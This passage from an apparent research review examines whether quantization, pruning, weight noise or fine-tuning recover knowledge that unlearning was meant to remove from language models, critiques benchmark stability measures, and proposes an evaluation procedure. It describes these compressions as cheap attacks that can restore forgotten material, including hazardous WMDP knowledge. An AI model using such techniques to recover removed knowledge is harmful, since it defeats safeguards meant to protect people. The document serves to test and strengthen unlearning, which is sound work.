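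Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that rounding undoes unlearning in language models because they have many more weights, so unlearning changes each one by less. A rough calculation supports this. Their classifier has about 11 million weights, and the distances they plot are roughly 10 to 100. A distance of 10 means a typical change of 0.003 per weight, about 2,500 times the change that Sadhu and colleagues measured after whole-model gradient ascent on a language model with 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning can evidently reverse an edit that is large enough to survive rounding.

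Distance should therefore help to predict whether an edit survives rounding, but it isn't enough on its own. The total distance in that language model was about 0.11. Spread over 8 billion weights, this moves each one by a tiny fraction of a 4-bit bin. If the same distance came from only 10,000 weights, each would move by 0.0011, more than the bin width of 8.4e-4 used earlier, and nearly all of their stored values would change. Bin width and the coordination of the changes also matter.

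There is little direct evidence from language models. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiments, making the edit 17 times larger per weight did not reduce the share of knowledge that rounding recovered. *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that changes the model along a single direction. On TOFU, this method had the best forget quality of those compared at 8 bits but did worse at 4 bits. The paper suggests that the edit is too localized to survive coarse rounding. That would be surprising if concentrating the edit made each change larger, so testing the explanation requires measuring the individual changes.

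RepSelect also shows that distance alone doesn't determine how well unlearning resists relearning. Sondej and colleagues argue that the direction of an edit matters more than its strength, since their method resisted fine-tuning by avoiding the directions that fine-tuning uses. But they compared methods at equal side effects rather than equal distance, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes.

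The 150 TOFU models would be good for measuring this. Their learning rates vary at least fivefold within each method, which should produce a wide range of distances, and Lee, Kim and Jo have already run both tests on them. Comparing each model's recovery in the two tests with its distance, its edit size relative to the quantization bins and its direction of change would show whether the same property protects against recovery in both.

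## Adding weight-perturbation tests to an assessment of removal

Khan and Sohel think an assessment of removal needs both fine-tuning and rounding tests, even though fine-tuning usually recovers more hidden knowledge. They want every unlearning paper to report forget-set accuracy at 4 bits alongside the usual full-precision scores. They would also report forget-set accuracy at 8 bits, retain-set accuracy at 4 bits, and the mean and standard deviation of the 4-bit result over at least three random seeds.

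Khan and Sohel say that none of this requires retraining, which is true of the accuracy scores. Measuring the spread across seeds, however, means unlearning the model three times, because the seeds affect the unlearning run itself. They also expect the 8-bit score to be exactly 0.000 and would treat anything else as a warning sign. A model that never saw the forget set could fail that check by guessing some answers correctly. Their own method scored 0.045 when they quantized the model to 8 bits with standard software.

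Zhang and colleagues treat quantization as a normal step in running a model and make resistance to it a new objective for unlearning. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), Lang and colleagues' study of simpler optimizers, similarly classifies quantization as unintentional tampering and relearning as intentional. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), which introduced MASC, instead calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it doesn't need crafted prompts or training on the forget set.

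Both descriptions can be right, since a company might round a model to save memory and somebody else might round it to recover the knowledge. If the worry is accidental recovery, it is enough to test the formats in common use. Testing for deliberate recovery has to cover more, because an attacker can choose any format or prune the model to whatever sparsity works best.

Dorna and colleagues are more cautious about making the test routine. They consider stress tests best suited to a final audit before release, because the tests take computation and an auditor may not have the weights. The objection about computation applies more to relearning than to simple rounding, which involves no training. An outside auditor could also test a company's 4-bit model without its weights, by sending it questions.

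### How two benchmarks use quantization

Dorna and colleagues used quantization mainly to find out which measures of forgetting can be trusted. They used eight methods to unlearn 10% of TOFU's authors from Llama-3.2-1B, then applied 4-bit quantization to the models trained at a learning rate of 1e-5. They left out any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility or hadn't forgotten enough according to the measure being tested.

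If a measure shows that a model has forgotten, rounding the model shouldn't reverse that verdict. With k as a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model shows more forgotten knowledge, their stability measure is

$$Q_{\text{text}}=\min\left(\frac{k_{\text{before}}}{k_{\text{after}}},\,1\right)$$

The result drops if k rises after rounding, but not if k falls. The paper's text labels the two scores the other way round, but its plots mark increases as failures, which fits only the version given here.

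Stability was 0.93 for overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, but only 0.60 for the probability of the correct answer. Rounding therefore often raised that probability without changing the models' answers much. The formula makes small changes look large, since a rise from 0.06 to 0.10 gives a stability of 0.60. The team also chose the learning rate at which they expected rounding to have the most effect. Stability fell further when they included the damaged models again, perhaps because rounding partly repaired them, as it did with RMU in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

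*Open-MMUnlearning*, the image-and-text benchmark, checks its measures in a similar way but divides forgetting scores instead of knowledge scores:

$$Q_{\text{image}}=\min\left(\frac{1-k_{\text{after}}}{1-k_{\text{before}}},\,1\right)$$

This assumes that the forgetting score is one minus the knowledge score. If the knowledge score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the stability figure is 0.95, whereas Dorna and colleagues' formula gives 0.50. The two benchmarks' stability figures therefore can't be compared directly. In both benchmarks, however, answer probability was less stable under rounding than word overlap.

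*Open-MMUnlearning* also includes quantization in its ranking of unlearning methods. It rounds each unlearned model to 4 bits and calculates

$$F=\frac{1}{3}\left[(1-a_{\text{blank}})+(1-a_{\text{class}})+(1-r)\right]$$

where the two a's are accuracy on fill-in-the-blank and classification questions about the forget set, and r is word overlap in free answers. The benchmark averages F with two other results, then averages the outcome with two other kinds of robustness, and finally averages that with forgetting and utility. Quantization therefore counts for only 1/27 of the overall score, or just under 4%.

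A high F doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning worked. Gradient ascent scored 0.999 after rounding because the model could hardly answer anything, and its utility was 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper gives a similar warning about this method's robustness scores. The target model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.752 at 4 bits, so close to the retrained model's 0.768 that even complete recovery would barely change the score.

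The benchmark's appendix describes a better procedure, which measures the change in the forget-set score after rounding and reports it next to the change on similar retained questions. It treats simple rounding, GPTQ and AWQ as separate tests and records their settings. A rise on the forget set counts as recovery of the targeted knowledge only if the retained score doesn't change by a similar amount.

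That rule would exclude some of the clearest recoveries on MUSE. After gradient ascent with the KL term on News, for example, 4-bit rounding raised the scores on forget-set and retained questions by similar amounts. But the rounded model scored 50.9 on forget-set questions, compared with 36.0 for the rounded retrained model, so general repair doesn't explain the result. A retrained model rounded in the same way is therefore a better control than the retain set.

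Few benchmarks include compression in their main results. The original designs of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP don't score compressed models. The OpenUnlearning software can load models at 4 or 8 bits, but Dorna and colleagues' ranking of methods uses no stress tests. Fan and colleagues tested quantization on only two of their twelve methods. Neither OpenUnlearning nor *Open-MMUnlearning* lists pruning or weight noise among its stress tests.

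### Costs and blind spots

The main argument for a quantization test is that it takes little effort and checks something people do in practice. Khan and Sohel point out that switching to 4 bits can take a single line of code. They describe a regulator who tests a model at 16 bits while the company runs it at 4, and health and legal services that need a small model to run on their own devices. In both cases, the full-precision score comes from a different model than the one in use.

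Fine-tuning on unrelated text can be a stronger test than rounding without teaching the model the answers. In Khan and Sohel's experiment, fine-tuning on 200 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, recovered more than simulated 4-bit rounding. Alpaca is very unlikely to have taught the model anything about TOFU's invented authors. Khan and Sohel also argue that rounding needs no data about the forget set, whereas fine-tuning needs relevant text and at least 50 steps, but this result contradicts the claim that the text must be relevant.

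Developers can also fit an unlearning method to a known rounding format, and the result depends heavily on which format they test. When Khan and Sohel merged their gradient-ascent adapters into the model, forget-set accuracy was 0.070 at 16 bits, 0.110 at 8 bits and 0.014 at 4 bits. Someone who tested only the merged 4-bit model would conclude that rounding had improved the forgetting. Anyone reporting a 4-bit score therefore needs to name the format and state whether the adapters were merged first.

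I think a quantization test is worth including because it takes little compute, as long as it doesn't replace relearning. The case for including pruning and noise in every assessment is weaker, because there is less evidence about them and a useful sweep needs many more runs. They are most useful when the unlearning method trains the model to withstand rounding.

### Whether the released model is safe and whether the knowledge is gone

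A quantization test can show fairly directly whether a 4-bit model reveals the forgotten material, which a company needs to know if it plans to release that model. The test gives only partial evidence about whether the weights still contain the material, which somebody who has asked for their data to be deleted may want to know.

Quantization recovered none of the WMDP knowledge in Fan and colleagues' NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B, but fine-tuning on an unrelated task recovered much of it. If a company ran the quantized model on its own servers and users could only send it questions, the quantization result would be relevant and somewhat reassuring. It would offer little reassurance if the company published the weights, because anybody could then fine-tune them.

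If knowledge returns when a model's weights are rounded to 4 bits, the 16-bit weights must still have held it. A company that runs only the 16-bit version on its own servers wouldn't expose the knowledge through rounding, but it couldn't truthfully say that the weights no longer contained it.

The right comparison also depends on the purpose of the test. For a release decision, the level of forbidden knowledge in the compressed model matters more than whether rounding raised it. If rounding lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.40, it has not recovered any knowledge, but 0.40 may still be too high. To find out whether the weights hold the knowledge, researchers can use any change that adds no information, including pruning so heavy that the model would be too poor to release.

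Khan and Sohel's durability certificate can support a claim about the model versions it covers, but not a claim that the knowledge is gone. They advise testing the model at 4-bit precision before declaring compliance with European data-protection law, but an accuracy score can't show what the law requires a company to remove.

### A test procedure

No published study follows all of the steps below, but each one addresses a problem in the experiments described so far.

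1. Confirm that the model has forgotten at full precision. Compare it with the target and retrained models, and check its utility. If it still answers the forget-set questions, it has already failed. If it can't answer anything, a low score says nothing about the forgetting.

2. Choose the final unlearned model before running the stress tests. *Open-MMUnlearning* trained 150 configurations and kept robustness out of the choice between them, so that it wouldn't favor models that happened to pass. Developers who want to use rounding during development should hold back other formats for the final test.

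3. Compress the target, unlearned and retrained models in exactly the same way. Record the software, the format, the size of each group of weights and any sample text, and keep material about the forget set out of that text. On WMDP, compare the unlearned model with chance accuracy and the compressed target instead.

4. Test every format planned for release, in the form that people will run. If the release will have merged adapters, merge them before rounding. For published weights, add the common 8-bit and 4-bit formats even if the company doesn't plan to provide them, because users can make those versions themselves.

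5. Sweep pruning and noise levels in small steps. The largest recovery from pruning came at 20% sparsity on TOFU and 45% on WMDP, so one or two levels could miss it. The noise sweep should start below the size of a typical 4-bit rounding error. Discard settings at which the target model has lost most of its utility. If only the unlearned model collapses, record that setting as inconclusive instead of counting it as a pass.

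6. Score free answers as well as probabilities. Take several samples of each free answer, and compare the probability of the correct answer with those of plausible wrong ones. Dorna and colleagues' stability results show why both are useful. Fan and colleagues also recommend reporting utility with every claim of robustness.

7. Repeat anything that involves chance. Noise tests need several random draws, and a claim about an unlearning method needs several unlearning runs. Khan and Sohel's three SalUn runs used the same settings, yet one came within 0.001 of their 4-bit limit of 0.05 and another scored 0.147.

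8. Report the worst result along with the full set. Sondej and colleagues did this for fine-tuning on general text by trying three step sizes and reporting the one that recovered the most. For compression, calculate the recovery fraction at each setting and report the highest, with the raw scores. As with noise levels, find the worst setting on half of the questions and measure it on the other half.

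An average can't replace the last step, because failures to recover in several formats may hide recovery in one. When testing many models, it also helps to count recoveries and declines separately, as Lee, Kim and Jo did in their plots.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A model fails if, after the same treatment, it shows more forgotten knowledge than the retrained model, by a gap larger than the normal variation between retrained models. Measuring that variation means training more than one retrained model where possible. A failure is good evidence that the unlearned weights still held the knowledge, since neither rounding nor noise could have added it. If the failure occurs in a planned release format, that version isn't ready for release.

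A rise in the score does not by itself show that unlearning failed. MASC's score on questions about the forgotten MUSE News articles rose by 9.4 points at 4 bits, to 28.8, but this was still below the 36.0 that the retrained model scored at 4 bits in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies, but MASC's result could come from guessing and general knowledge of the news.

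A pass shows that the tested versions didn't reveal the knowledge in response to the questions asked. A company running one of those versions on its own servers may not need to know much more, although other prompts could still get around the unlearning. A pass is weaker evidence that the knowledge has left the weights, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test detects knowledge that is still there.

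Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that an unlearned model has only suppressed its knowledge, and that a test exposes suppressed knowledge half the time and wrongly fails 5% of models that have lost it. A failure raises the chance of suppression to about 98%, while a pass lowers it only to about 68%. If the developers had fitted their unlearning method to the test, so that the test caught suppressed knowledge only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to about 79%.

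Passing several compression tests is weaker evidence of removal if the tests all miss the same models. For example, an edit large enough to survive one 4-bit format may survive others for the same reason. A relearning test adds more information because it changes the weights differently. If a model passes the compression tests but regains the knowledge much faster than the retrained model learns it, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, though the compressed versions may still be suitable for use behind a company's interface.
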